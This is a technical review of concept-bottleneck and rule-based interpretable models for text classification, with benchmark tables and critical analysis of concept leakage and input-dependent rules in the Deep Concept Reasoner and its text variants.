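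The search returns a series of lists, and the system combines their predictions. How often a concept appears in the series indicates how strongly the data support it. In a model of hospital readmission, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the lists and "being stable at discharge" in 12%. Feng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the search concentrates, as the data grow, on the lists that best predict the label, even if the language model's suggestions are poorly calibrated. This result doesn't establish whether a concept in those lists is a cause or an equally predictive stand-in.

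One test of whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts used real clinical notes with artificial outcomes generated from five known concepts: alcohol use, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the true concepts, and its concept lists were closer to the true list with 800 notes than with 100. It still alternated among several versions of the smoking question that were hard to distinguish using the data.

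To predict readmission, they trained on 1,000 heart-failure patients and tested on 500. The hospital's existing model had an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding four concepts from the notes raised it to 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement is uncertain. Four clinicians rated the relevance of the new concepts at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with at most 2.1 for the alternatives.

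### Similarity scores instead of questions

Asking a language model about every concept in every text is impractical for large datasets. DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, has 560,000 training texts, so a list of 476 concepts would require almost 267 million questions. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) uses ChatGPT only to generate the list, with one query per class. A sentence-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, then scores each concept by taking the dot product of its vector and the text's vector. Scoring the largest datasets this way took about 1.6 hours, while labeling 1,000 texts with a language model took 8.8 hours.

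These scores can be wrong, so a second step corrects them. It keeps a concept's score only if the score is positive and ChatGPT proposed the concept for the text's true class. All other scores become zero. A pretrained encoder and a concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores, and a linear layer with few nonzero weights learns the label from them. With RoBERTa as the encoder, the accuracies in percent were:

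| Model | Movie sentences (SST2) | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 94.62 | 97.78 | 95.08 | 99.17 |
| Similarity scores | 90.12 | 93.12 | 90.09 | 98.31 |
| Corrected scores | 94.07 | 98.06 | 94.53 | 99.28 |

The correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the ordinary classifier, but it uses the class label. If ChatGPT proposed "championship game" for sports and "quarterly profits" for business, a business article about a football club's finances has a target of zero for "championship game", whatever the article mentions. On DBpedia, a text can have nonzero targets for only 34 of the 476 concepts on average. A layer that reproduced these targets perfectly would reveal the class through which group of concepts was active, even if someone shuffled the names within each group. The higher accuracy is therefore poor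 evidence that the concept scores became more correct.

Other tests suggest that the names do carry some meaning. Crowdworkers rated how well each concept's name fit the texts that activated it most strongly, and the average was 4.12 out of 5. A comparison model, trained on labels that a smaller language model gave to 1,000 texts, scored 2.75. Sun and colleagues also removed the concept "Overpriced" from their Yelp model, which changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews said the place was overpriced. This check is more informative than the three example reviews that Bidusa and Markovitch gave for their similar experiment, but it also implies that roughly one in five of the reviews with changed predictions had no clear complaint about price.

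Feng and colleagues object to graded scores in general. If a bird has a blue breast, a person asked whether it is gray answers 0, but a similarity model might return 0.2 because the colors are related. A predictor can then use that 0.2 as a clue to the species, even though the score doesn't reflect a gray breast. Feng and colleagues prefer yes-or-no answers, with probabilities only where the language model is unsure, and they never train the concept values jointly with the label. *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) instead classifies texts only by their similarity to the discovered concepts, because a few examples per class are not enough to train a separate concept model.

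### How many concepts are enough?

Shortening a list of concepts makes it easier to read but may leave out something the label depends on. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, add concepts until an unrestricted bypass no longer helps much. A language model with 9 billion parameters first names the topics in each text, and a clustering algorithm merges similar ones, such as "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature", which both become "supernatural entities". Each candidate's score is its importance to the original classifier's predictions multiplied by how easily it can be detected in that classifier's internal vectors. The starting list includes at least one concept for at least 99% of the training texts.

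At each step, the method trains one model with only the concepts and another with a bypass from the encoder to the label. When the concept-only model performs at least 95% as well as the one with the bypass, the method stops and discards the bypass. The results below are for BERT and are percentages, except for the number of concepts. C³M and the similarity-based classifier (CB-LLM) used the larger number of concepts.

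| Dataset | Accuracy, no concepts | Accuracy, Bhan | Concept F1, Bhan | Concept F1, C³M | Concept F1, CB-LLM | Number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.6 | 74.5 | 68.8 | 56.0 | 12 vs. 41 |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.5 | 92.9 | 79.5 | 56.0 | 18 vs. 63 |
| Legal clauses | 95.6 | 96.1 | 80.2 | 64.7 | 47.7 | 13 vs. 78 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 29.2 | 15 vs. 57 |
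| Movie genres | 91.7 | 92.7 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 29.8 | 14 vs. 68 |

The lists are much shorter, usually with little or no loss of accuracy, and the models detect their concepts more reliably, partly because the selection favors concepts that are easy to detect. CB-LLM scores low partly because the test had to turn its graded values into yes-or-no answers.

For these results, the language model answered a separate question for each concept in each text, as in C³M. When Bhan and colleagues instead used their own labeling method, which needs only one query per text, concept F1 fell from 74.5% to 52.1% on AG News and from 84.5% to 50.4% on movie genres.

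"Complete" also has a narrow meaning here, because the stopping condition compares the model only with its own bypass version. The medical model met the condition but was still six points less accurate than the original classifier. Leakage could also let a model meet the condition even when an important concept is missing, because the bypass will add little if jointly trained concept values carry extra information about the label.

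### Filters and guarantees

Some problems are easy to screen for. *Concept Flow Models* (2026), which classifies images, discards any proposed concept that contains a class name and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) collects concepts from batches with equal numbers of texts from each class, then drops those that are rare or that fit every class about equally. The class-name filter would not catch "Customer Recommendation", because that name contains no star rating.

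Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, attach a statistical guarantee to machine-made labels. They worked with images, but the procedure needs only a confidence value for each label. A language model lists concepts for each class, and an object detector looks for them in each image. The procedure keeps the concepts whose confidence is at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ accepts more concepts.

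Three losses between 0 and 1 measure the resulting set. They are high if the set matches the image poorly relative to other classes' concepts, if it leaves out part of the class's list, or if its concepts lack variety. The user chooses an acceptable level α for each loss. On N held-out images, the method finds the smallest λ for which the average loss is at most

α − (1 − α)/N

With α = 0.2 and N = 500, this limit is 0.1984, slightly below α to allow for the limited sample. The method repeats this for each loss and uses the largest of the three values of λ. If shuffling the new images together with the held-out ones would not change the probabilities, the expected loss on a new image is at most α.

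The guarantee limits how much the set of accepted concepts leaves out, but not how many false labels it contains, so it is weaker than the phrase "reliable labels" suggests. None of the three losses compares a label with a person's judgment of whether the concept is present, and the calculation requires that accepting more concepts never increases any of the losses. Only the confidence cut-off and the preference for a small λ restrict false labels. A guarantee against them would need held-out examples with correct concept labels, so people would again have to do some of the labeling.

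### Concepts from a model's activations

Researchers can also look for concepts in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of asking the model for them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation vector by combining a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature matches one concept, but *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no theory of what the features should correspond to.

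They offer one. Their starting assumption is that hidden concepts z₁, z₂ and so on, such as tense, topic or sentiment, generate both a text x and the word that follows it. They then prove that the vector f(x) of a model trained to predict the next word is approximately

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁ | x), log p(z₂ | x), …] + b

where each log p(zᵢ | x) stands for the log-probabilities of all the values of that concept given the text, A is a matrix that mixes them, and b is a constant vector. Extracting concepts then means undoing the mixture. The result holds if the vocabulary is varied enough, if the text leaves almost no doubt about its concepts, and if the concept probabilities differ little from one next word to another. The second condition is demanding. A review that never mentions noise leaves the noise level open, so the concept would have to be "what the review says about noise" instead of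 how loud the room was.

The theory changes how the method should enforce sparsity, the requirement that only a few concepts are active at once. A feature near 0 is inactive in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but here the values are log probabilities, so 0 means the concept is certain to be present and a probability of 0.01 gives about −4.6. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the sparsity penalty to the probabilities, not their logarithms. They tried twelve versions on models from the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and report advantages over sparse autoencoders, including on a downstream task that spans 113 datasets.

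Sparsity is needed because many different mixtures produce the same f(x). It narrows the choice, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that several sparse solutions may fit equally well and that some may capture noise. The extracted components also have no names. Language models can name them, but Ranjbar and colleagues, who used this method, warn that a generated name can sound plausible even when the evidence for it is weak. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), which builds image classifiers from extracted concepts, collects about 1,000 labeled examples per concept after naming and trains the concept layer only on the labeled image–concept pairs.

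### What a bad concept does to a rule

Tan and colleagues warn that missing or poorly defined concepts can skew a model's explanations. A rule can make the problem harder to notice because it looks like a complete account of the decision. Suppose diners call a restaurant good exactly when the food is good and the wait is short, but the concept list contains only food and service. Half the restaurants have good food and, independently, half have good service. The wait is short at 80% of those with good service and 20% of the rest. The best available rule is then "good food and good service". It is right for every restaurant with bad food and for 80% of those with good food, or 90% overall. The rule is easy to read, but it uses service in place of the real cause, the wait. If a user sets "good service" to 1, the prediction may change from bad to good even though the wait is as long as before.

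Label errors affect rules unevenly. Suppose an encoder treats food and service as yes-or-no concepts, judges each as accurately as ChatGPT did for Tan and colleagues, and makes independent errors. When a restaurant's food and service are both good, the rule "good food and good service" gives the correct result only if both labels are correct, which happens about 61% of the time (0.779 × 0.787). When both are bad, the rule fails only if both labels are wrong, so it is correct about 95% of the time. Each concept added to the conjunction makes the rule more likely to miss a good restaurant.

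Duplicate concepts can distort a rule even when every label is correct. If the list contains both "good food" and "tasty dishes", each with a truth degree of 0.8, their conjunction has a degree of 0.64 in product logic because the same opinion is counted twice. Gödel logic avoids this by taking the minimum, which is still 0.8. However, training could put either concept in the rule, and a reader might think the choice matters.

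A misnamed concept can make a rule misleading. In one of Bhan and colleagues' examples, replacing "Pfizer" with "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" with "AI" changed a news story's predicted class from business to technology and activated a concept labeled "Security and identification methods". A rule that used this concept might classify news stories correctly, but a reader would conclude that this story was about security.

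## How can a neural network write a rule that is then executed?

If diners care about the wait but the concept list leaves it out, even the best rule makes mistakes. A designer can add the missing concept if someone notices it is missing. Another option is to represent each concept with several numbers instead of one, so that the entry for "good service" can also hold information from the review about the wait. This restores accuracy but makes the predictor unreadable. The Deep Concept Reasoner is meant to make it readable again. A network uses the richer entries only to write a rule, and the rule computes the label from truth degrees.

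### Two vectors for every concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, built each concept's embedding from two vectors of equal length. One, v⁺, stands for the concept being true, and the other, v⁻, for its being false. A scoring function reads both and returns the truth degree p. The model then mixes them:

v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

Suppose that for one review the "true" vector for good service is (2, 1), the "false" vector is (−1, 3), and p is 0.2. The mixture weights the "true" vector by 0.2 and the "false" vector by 0.8, which gives (0.4 − 0.8, 0.2 + 2.4), or (−0.4, 2.6). The model joins the mixtures for all concepts into one list, and a linear layer computes the label from it. The parts of the model are trained together.

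To correct "good service" to true, a user sets p to 1, which replaces the mixture with (2, 1). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also made such corrections during training, randomly replacing p with the true concept label a quarter of the time, which made later corrections more effective. Corrections had little effect in models that used a bypass instead.

The gain in accuracy was largest where the concepts gave too little information about the label. Each example in an artificial task called Dot contains two random arrows, and the label is whether they point in roughly the same direction. The concepts describe only how each arrow compares with a fixed reference arrow, which isn't enough to determine the label. On this task, concept embeddings beat models with one number per concept by up to 45%. On photographs of celebrities, with six concepts for 256 classes, concept embeddings scored about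 5% higher than an ordinary network without concepts.

These results occur because v⁺ and v⁻ both depend on the input. A review about a long wait and one about a short wait can both have a truth degree of 0.2 for service but different service vectors, and the linear layer can use that difference.

### What the vectors hide

The same freedom makes the predictor unreadable. A linear layer over truth degrees has one weight for service, while a linear layer over vectors has one for every coordinate of the service vector, and no coordinate has a meaning of its own. A reader who knows all the truth degrees and weights still can't work out the prediction.

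Training requires only that the two vectors for a concept reveal whether the concept holds. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, point out that the vectors can then also carry an arbitrary amount of other information. In their experiments, label accuracy rose and fell with the amount of information the vectors held about the label, but not with concept accuracy. They also cite a result on bird photographs in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left label accuracy essentially unchanged. Accuracy should have dropped if the predictions had depended mainly on the named concepts.

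Stronger concept supervision didn't solve the problem. As Parisini and colleagues increased it, leaked information disappeared from the truth degrees, but the vectors held more and more information about other concepts. Inspecting only the truth degrees would therefore have been falsely reassuring.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had seen similar patterns and interpreted them more favorably, as signs of meaningful representations. The vectors for "has white wings" separated birds with white wings from the rest, and within each group birds of the same species lay close together. In another test, they trained a model on 28 of the 112 bird concepts and then predicted the other 84 from its vectors with 94.33% accuracy. Their interpretation may be fair, but a vector that can be used to identify the species and dozens of other properties contains much more information than the concept it is named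 after.

### A rule built from the vectors

Barbiero and colleagues kept the vectors but used them to build rules. In their Deep Concept Reasoner, each class has two small neural networks that read the concept vectors one at a time. The role network returns a number near 1 if the concept should appear plain in the rule and near 0 if it should be negated. The relevance network returns a number near 1 if the rule should include the concept and near 0 if it should ignore it. In their example, the rule for a banana is "not round and yellow", and it ignores softness because bananas can be soft or hard.

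The model then executes the rule on the truth degrees. Let cᵢ be the truth degree of concept i, sᵢ its role and rᵢ its relevance. In Gödel logic, the truth degree of the literal is

ℓᵢ = min( max(1 − sᵢ, cᵢ), max(1 − cᵢ, sᵢ) )

and the score of the class is

y = minᵢ max(1 − rᵢ, ℓᵢ)

The first formula measures how closely the role and the truth degree cᵢ agree. It returns cᵢ when the role is 1 and 1 − cᵢ when the role is 0. When the role is undecided, at exactly 0.5, the formula returns 0.5 whatever the truth degree, so the concept provides no information.

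In the second formula, relevance limits how far a literal can lower the score. A literal with relevance 1 keeps its value, while one with relevance 0 becomes 1 and so cannot lower the minimum. For relevance between 0 and 1, a false literal can lower the score only to 1 − rᵢ.

Take a review with truth degrees of 0.9 for good food, 0.2 for good service and 0.5 for quiet. Suppose the networks for the class "positive" give all three concepts a role of 1, with these relevance scores:

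| Concept | Truth degree | Role | Literal | Relevance | Floor (1 − relevance) | Larger of literal and floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Good service | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Quiet | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The smallest number in the last column is 0.2, so the review scores 0.2 for "positive". After rounding, the rule is "good food and good service", and the review does not satisfy it because of the service. A reader can check every step, and no step uses a coordinate of a vector. The class "negative" has its own networks, so it has its own rule and score.

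Because each network processes one vector at a time, the model can also accept concepts it wasn't trained on. A decision tree can't do this, since it requires a fixed list of inputs in a fixed order.

### Keeping rules short

With dozens of concepts, a rule that included all of them would be hard to read. Barbiero and colleagues therefore make the concepts compete for relevance. The relevance network first gives each concept a raw score uᵢ. The model then computes

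γᵢ = uᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

rᵢ = σ(γᵢ − τ · mean of all γ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. When τ is 1, the logarithm cancels out, and relevance depends only on how far a concept's raw score lies above or below the average. Raising the score of one concept then lowers the relevance of the others. Since γ is never positive, a higher τ raises every relevance score and produces longer rules. With made-up raw scores of 3 for food, 2 for service and −2 for quiet, the results are:

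| Temperature τ | Food | Service | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.34 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the rule contains only food at the lowest setting and both food and service at the other two.

Barbiero and colleagues set τ to 100 for their three artificial tasks. With two or three concepts, the formula then makes every relevance score practically 1, so the concepts no longer compete. This fits the published rules for a task called Trigonometry. The label depends on two hidden numbers, but every rule contained all three concepts, including one about a third number that doesn't affect the label. Rules for two other datasets were shorter on average than the formula would give if τ were also 100, with 13.57 of 30 concepts for molecules and a single concept for faces. Barbiero and colleagues don't explain why.

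### When the rule follows from the answer

Now suppose a diner writes, "The food was wonderful. Our waiter was rude, but every dish came within minutes," and is happy overall. The truth degrees are again 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. The correct label is positive because the wait was short. Waiting time isn't on the list of concepts, but the service vector can record it.

The role network can detect the short wait from that vector and set the role of service to 0. The service literal becomes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is above its floor of 0.2. The three numbers are now 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, so the review scores 0.8 for "positive" instead of 0.2. The rounded rule is "good food and not good service". This rule is true of the review and produces the correct label by a calculation that anyone can check, but it also suggests that poor service counts in a restaurant's favor, and it doesn't include the wait.

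The network could have reached the same label by lowering the relevance of service to 0.1. The floor and the score would then both be 0.9, and the rule would be "good food". That rule looks more sensible, though it also omits the wait.

If a concept's truth degree is close to 0 or 1, the network can make its literal true by choosing the matching role and false by choosing the opposite one. It can therefore produce a high score by matching every role to the concept values, or a low score by choosing the opposite role for one relevant concept. The concepts limit the outcome only when they are all near 0.5, where both roles give about the same result. So the network that writes the rule can determine the answer, and the symbolic step only carries it out.

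Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, proved a similar result for a more restricted design, in which a network picks a rule from a stored set instead of writing a new one. Three rules are enough for the network to give either answer, whatever the values of the concepts. The first has no conditions and is always true, the second requires every concept to be true, and the third requires every concept to be false. To answer yes, the network picks the first. To answer no, it picks the second if at least one concept is false, and the third if they are all true. Debot and colleagues call a selector using these rules simply a "proxy for y", the label. The Deep Concept Reasoner can write these three rules and every other conjunction.

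The role network sees only one concept's vector at a time, but that vector can also carry information about the label and other concepts, because the encoder computes it from the whole input. Parisini and colleagues found such information in vectors of this kind. Barbiero and colleagues took the vectors for most of their experiments from a concept embedding model that had already learned to predict the same labels, so the service vector could contain something close to the label.

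A trained model need not behave this way. When the concepts fully determine the label, the network can succeed by writing rules that hold for every input. But training rewards correct scores, and nothing in the formulas favors a sensible rule over an absurd one with the same score.

### What one rule says about other inputs

To get an overview of the local rules, Barbiero and colleagues collect those for a class from the training examples, round them to ordinary true-or-false logic, and join them with "or". In the XOR task, the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is true. The local rules for that label are "not A and B" and "A and not B", and the merged formula is

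label 1 ⇔ (not A and B) or (A and not B)

This formula is correct.

Merging works less well when the network that writes the rules uses information from outside the concepts. Suppose the rule for one review is "good food and good service" and the rule for another is "good food and not good service". Joined with "or", they reduce to "good food", because the service can be good or bad. The merged formula classifies the first example review as positive, although the model gave it a score of only 0.2. The formula omits the network's choice of rule for each review, which determined the label in this case.

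Rules can also be used to find counterfactuals, which are changes that would have led to a different prediction. The method ranks the concepts in a rule by relevance and reverses their truth values one after another until the prediction changes. If a true rule consists of a few strongly relevant literals, one reversal is usually enough. For the happy diner, reversing the truth value of "good food" from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.1.

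That result makes sense, but the same rule also implies, oddly, that politer service would have made the review negative. If the value for service rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the rule stays fixed, the service literal falls to 0.2, and so does the score. If someone instead edited the review and ran the model again, the encoder would produce new vectors and the networks might write another rule. A counterfactual based on the current rule therefore does not reliably predict what the model would do with a different text.

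In the tests, reversing the most relevant concepts quickly lowered the model's confidence on the three artificial tasks, at about the same rate as a decision tree's. Lowering the model's confidence on molecules took many more reversals. The area under the confidence curve (lower is better) was 0.705, compared with 0.185 for the tree. Barbiero and colleagues attribute this to rules that gave equal relevance to a larger set of concepts.

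### Tests on digits, faces and molecules

None of the original experiments used text. The best-known one used pairs of images of handwritten digits, labeled only with their sums. Each image has ten concepts, one for each digit, and each pair has 19 possible sums. The Deep Concept Reasoner had to learn both to recognize the digits and to add them, and it reached 97.4% accuracy. Four systems that received the rules of addition in advance scored between 97.2% and 98.0%.

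The model's rules are more impressive than its accuracy. Merged over 10,000 training examples, they included all 100 correct combinations of two digits and one false rule, that 3 and 6 make 8. The false rule occurred only once, compared with 89 times for the correct rule for 3 and 6. Without digit labels, the model's concepts had no names, so the researchers had to work out afterwards which digit each one stood for.

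This result needed two additions to the design. The first forced the digit recognizer to commit to a single digit for each image. The second was another predictor that had to compute the sum from the concept probabilities alone. Barbiero and colleagues explain that this predictor was meant to stop the model from relying only on the embeddings. They anticipated that the model might otherwise put the answer into the embeddings and leave the concepts without meaning.

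On XOR, the rounded rules matched the four true ones. Rounding changed the predicted label in at most 0.02% of cases, so the readable rules were faithful to the fuzzy ones. But in both XOR and digit addition, the concepts fully determine the label, so these tests can't show what the network does when the concepts are incomplete.

The largest gains over readable models, up to about 25% in AUC, came on two other tasks, Dot and photographs of faces. Barbiero and colleagues say this is because the vectors in these tasks held more information than the truth degrees. But the final step of the model uses only truth degrees, so any extra information in the vectors could affect the label only through the choice of roles and relevance, as in the example of the happy diner.

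The test on faces was an extreme case. The models trained on the three most common attributes, then had to make predictions from the third, fourth and fifth most common. Readable models did little better than chance because two of their three inputs now represented different attributes. The Deep Concept Reasoner still worked well because the new vectors correlated with the old ones. This flexibility is useful, but it also suggests that the predictions depended heavily on the vectors, since most of the named concepts in the rules had changed.

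In the Trigonometry task, the label is whether the sum of two hidden numbers is positive, and the concepts are whether each number is positive. When one number is positive and the other negative, which happens half the time, the concepts don't determine the label. A predictor limited to the true yes-or-no concepts can therefore be right in about 75% of cases at best. Barbiero and colleagues list four mistakes by their model and attribute them to wrongly predicted concepts. But in all four, the concepts mark the first number as negative and the second as positive, so the model might have made these mistakes even if it had predicted every concept correctly.

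Debot and colleagues later reran the Deep Concept Reasoner with product logic instead of Gödel logic, and rounded its concepts to 0 or 1 to prevent leakage through the truth degrees. On digit addition it scored 90.70%, well below the original 97.4%, even though this time the concepts had labels. On birds its AUC was at chance. Evidently, training doesn't always find the right answer, even when the network has the power to decide it.

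They also repeated digit addition without the concepts for 0 and 1:

| Model | Accuracy, all digits (%) | Accuracy, no concepts for 0 and 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on rounded concepts | 97.41 | 72.51 |
| Decision tree on rounded concepts | 96.73 | 77.63 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.70 | 92.24 |

If all digits are equally common, 64% of pairs contain neither a 0 nor a 1. For the other 36%, even perfect concepts show that a digit is 0 or 1 but not which, so the best guess at the sum is right half the time. A fixed function of the remaining concepts therefore cannot exceed about 82% accuracy. With rounded concepts, the Deep Concept Reasoner scored 92.24%, so the extra ten points almost certainly came through the choice of rule. This is the clearest evidence that the rule writer can supply information missing from the concepts, although the comparison rests on only three training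 runs.

### Is it enough for the last step to be readable?

Barbiero and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their method in 2023. The global formula may not match the model's exact reasoning. Rules can become long when it takes many concepts to tell two classes apart. The method also depends on concept embeddings, which require either data with concept labels or a good way to discover concepts. The researchers recommended simpler models for tasks where such models are accurate enough.

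A later paper, *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025), defends this general approach and calls it "neural generation, interpretable execution". A network generates the concepts and the parameters of a simple model, such as a rule or a set of weights, and the simple model makes the prediction. The paper argues that a person needs to understand only this last step, just as someone can use a thermostat without knowing any electronics. It gives the example of a thermostat with 365 knobs, where only one knob works each day and a light shows which, so the owner never has to think about more than one at a time. Whether the network generates the right concepts has to be checked separately.

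This is a reasonable defense of the execution step. Given the truth degrees and the rule, a person can compute the score and find which literal lowered it, which a linear layer on concept vectors doesn't allow. But in the Deep Concept Reasoner the network generates the rule as well as the concepts, so checking only the concepts would reveal no problem with the happy diner's review. Food, service and noise all have the right values there, but the role of service in the rule is questionable.

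The same paper also proposes that a system is interpretable to a user if the user can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. This test is difficult for this design to meet. A user who already has the rule for a review can forecast its score, but the truth degrees of the next review are not enough on their own, because truth degrees of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 led to a score of 0.2 under one rule and 0.8 under another.

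Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) concede in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that when parameters depend on the input, nobody knows them in advance, so the model's behavior on new data is unpredictable and hard to verify. They propose limiting the network to a fixed memory of rules, as Debot and colleagues do, although the network still decides which rule applies.

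## What happened when rule-writing networks were applied to text?

De Santis and colleagues applied the Deep Concept Reasoner to text in June 2024, before CLMN appeared. They called their version R-ICEM, for rule-interpretable concept embedding model, and tested it alongside L-ICEM, which writes a linear equation for each text instead of a rule. The journal version, published a year later under a new title, *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025), proposed only the linear model.

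### A rule or an equation for each text

Both models follow one scheme. A language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, from which a small network computes a vector and a truth degree for each concept. For every class, further networks read the vectors and decide how each concept should count. R-ICEM then joins the concepts with "and", using the formulas of the Deep Concept Reasoner in Gödel logic. L-ICEM adds them up:

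ŷᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ + bᵢ

Here cⱼ is the truth degree of concept j, and wᵢⱼ is a weight between −1 and 1 that a network computes from the concept's vector. The offset bᵢ comes from all the vectors together.

L-ICEM can adapt its weights to each text. In an example from the journal version, a patient reports that a drug works but has a side effect that most other medications also cause. A fixed negative weight for side effects might make the prediction negative, but L-ICEM gives side effects little weight here and correctly predicts a positive review. No concept represents the fact that other drugs have the same side effect, so that fact can affect the prediction only through the weights, as the happy diner's short wait affected the rule.

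A rule can also use the absence of a concept as a condition, such as "not good service", whereas in a sum a concept with a truth degree of 0 adds nothing, whatever its weight. A review that complains about the food, service, ambiance and noise may have a truth degree of 0 for all four concepts. The predicted class then depends only on the offset, which comes from vectors that people can't interpret.

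### Three ways to get the concept values

In supervised training, the model learns the concept values from human labels. In generative training, Mistral's open-weight language model Mixtral 8x7B labels the training texts, and a smaller network learns to reproduce its labels. Tan and colleagues did something similar with ChatGPT.

In self-supervised training, Mixtral replaces the network that learns the concept values. It assigns 1 or 0 to each concept in every text, including new texts at prediction time, and these values are used directly as the truth degrees. De Santis and colleagues compare this to a language model intervening on every concept each time. Training minimizes only the error in the final label, but it still adjusts the vectors and the networks that generate the rules or equations.

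Mixtral also encodes the texts in the main experiments. The researchers prompt it for the meaning of each text in one word, and use Mixtral's internal vector of 4,096 numbers as the encoding. They don't fine-tune Mixtral, but they fine-tune BERT when they use it as an alternative encoder.

Mixtral's answers agreed with the human concept labels on 88.15% of cases in CEBaB and 89.34% in a set of drug reviews, both slightly higher than the supervised R-ICEM. On Italian comments, Mixtral's agreement was 70.74%, compared with 85.08% for R-ICEM.

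### Accuracy on four datasets

Besides CEBaB, the tests used three datasets. MultiEmotions-IT contains Italian comments on videos and advertisements, with joy, trust, sadness and surprise as concepts and the overall sentiment as the label. A dataset of drug reviews has two concepts, effectiveness and side effects. The last dataset consists of Reddit posts, some by users who said they had been diagnosed with depression. It has no human concept labels, so Mixtral proposed six concepts, including hopelessness and fatigue.

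The table gives average accuracy in percent over five runs, with Mixtral as the encoder.

| Model | Source of concept values | CEBaB | MultiEmotions-IT | Drug reviews | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | – | 88.80 | 75.67 | 63.66 | 97.18 |
| Decision tree | Supervised | 77.20 | 65.00 | 47.20 | – |
| Concept embeddings | Supervised | 89.60 | 77.02 | 66.81 | – |
| R-ICEM | Supervised | 87.20 | 76.33 | 65.40 | – |
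| L-ICEM | Supervised | 89.34 | 73.32 | 63.32 | – |
| R-ICEM | Generative | 87.80 | 80.82 | 63.12 | 96.48 |
| L-ICEM | Generative | 89.97 | 74.33 | 61.77 | 96.50 |
| R-ICEM | Self-supervised | 88.90 | 83.38 | 64.55 | 97.19 |
| L-ICEM | Self-supervised | 88.84 | 83.46 | 66.50 | 96.99 |

On CEBaB, the supervised R-ICEM was ten points more accurate than the decision tree and 1.6 points less accurate than the concept-free classifier. The self-supervised version was no less accurate than the classifier. In 2024, neither equations nor rules were consistently better. With human labels, equations did better on CEBaB and rules on the other two datasets.

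The large lead over simpler readable models calls for some caution because some of those models seem to have trained badly. On the drug task, which De Santis and colleagues describe as having two classes, a linear layer on supervised concepts averaged 34.60%. Always guessing the more common class would be right at least half the time.

### How much comes from Mixtral's answers?

The biggest gain over the concept-free classifier was on the Italian comments, where the self-supervised R-ICEM scored 83.38% against 75.67%. With human concept labels, the same model scored 76.33%, less than a point above the classifier. So nearly all of the gain came with Mixtral's answers, even though they matched the human labels less often. Mixtral's answers probably contained information about overall sentiment that the human emotion labels did not. The example in Mixtral's prompt may have encouraged this, since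 it labels a comment praising a new version of a song as showing joy, trust and surprise.

BERT allows a cleaner test because a BERT classifier without concepts receives nothing from Mixtral. Adding Mixtral's answers raised accuracy on the Italian comments from 75.67% to 80.47% with rules and 82.71% with equations, but lowered it on CEBaB from 90.67% to about 87% with either form. Self-supervision saves the work of labeling concepts, but it can lower accuracy.

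The original comparison on Italian comments may also have been unfair. The 2024 paper gives the concept-free classifiers based on Mixtral and BERT the same score, 75.67% with a standard deviation of 0.47, which suggests a copying error. The journal version keeps that score for BERT but gives 80.01% for Mixtral, which cuts the rule model's lead from 7.7 points to 3.5.

The journal version also reports results from prompting Mixtral directly for the final label. These results, and those of a decision tree that sees only Mixtral's concept answers, help to separate the sources of accuracy. All figures are percentages, and LICEM is the journal's name for a revised L-ICEM.

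| Dataset | Tree on Mixtral's answers | Rules, self-supervised | LICEM, self-supervised | No concepts | Mixtral asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 83.95 | 87.72 | 89.56 | 88.80 | 86.80 |
| MultiEmotions-IT | 78.44 | 83.47 | 84.49 | 80.01 | 80.06 |
| Drug reviews | 53.28 | 63.29 | 65.89 | 63.66 | 60.81 |
| Depression | 82.28 | 97.11 | 97.23 | 97.18 | 73.77 |
| IMDb movie reviews | 86.10 | 88.83 | 88.44 | 86.92 | 95.05 |
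| TREC-50 questions | 46.80 | 82.20 | 80.00 | 86.33 | 69.67 |
| Banking-77 queries | 8.34 | 88.55 | 89.29 | 91.81 | 78.34 |
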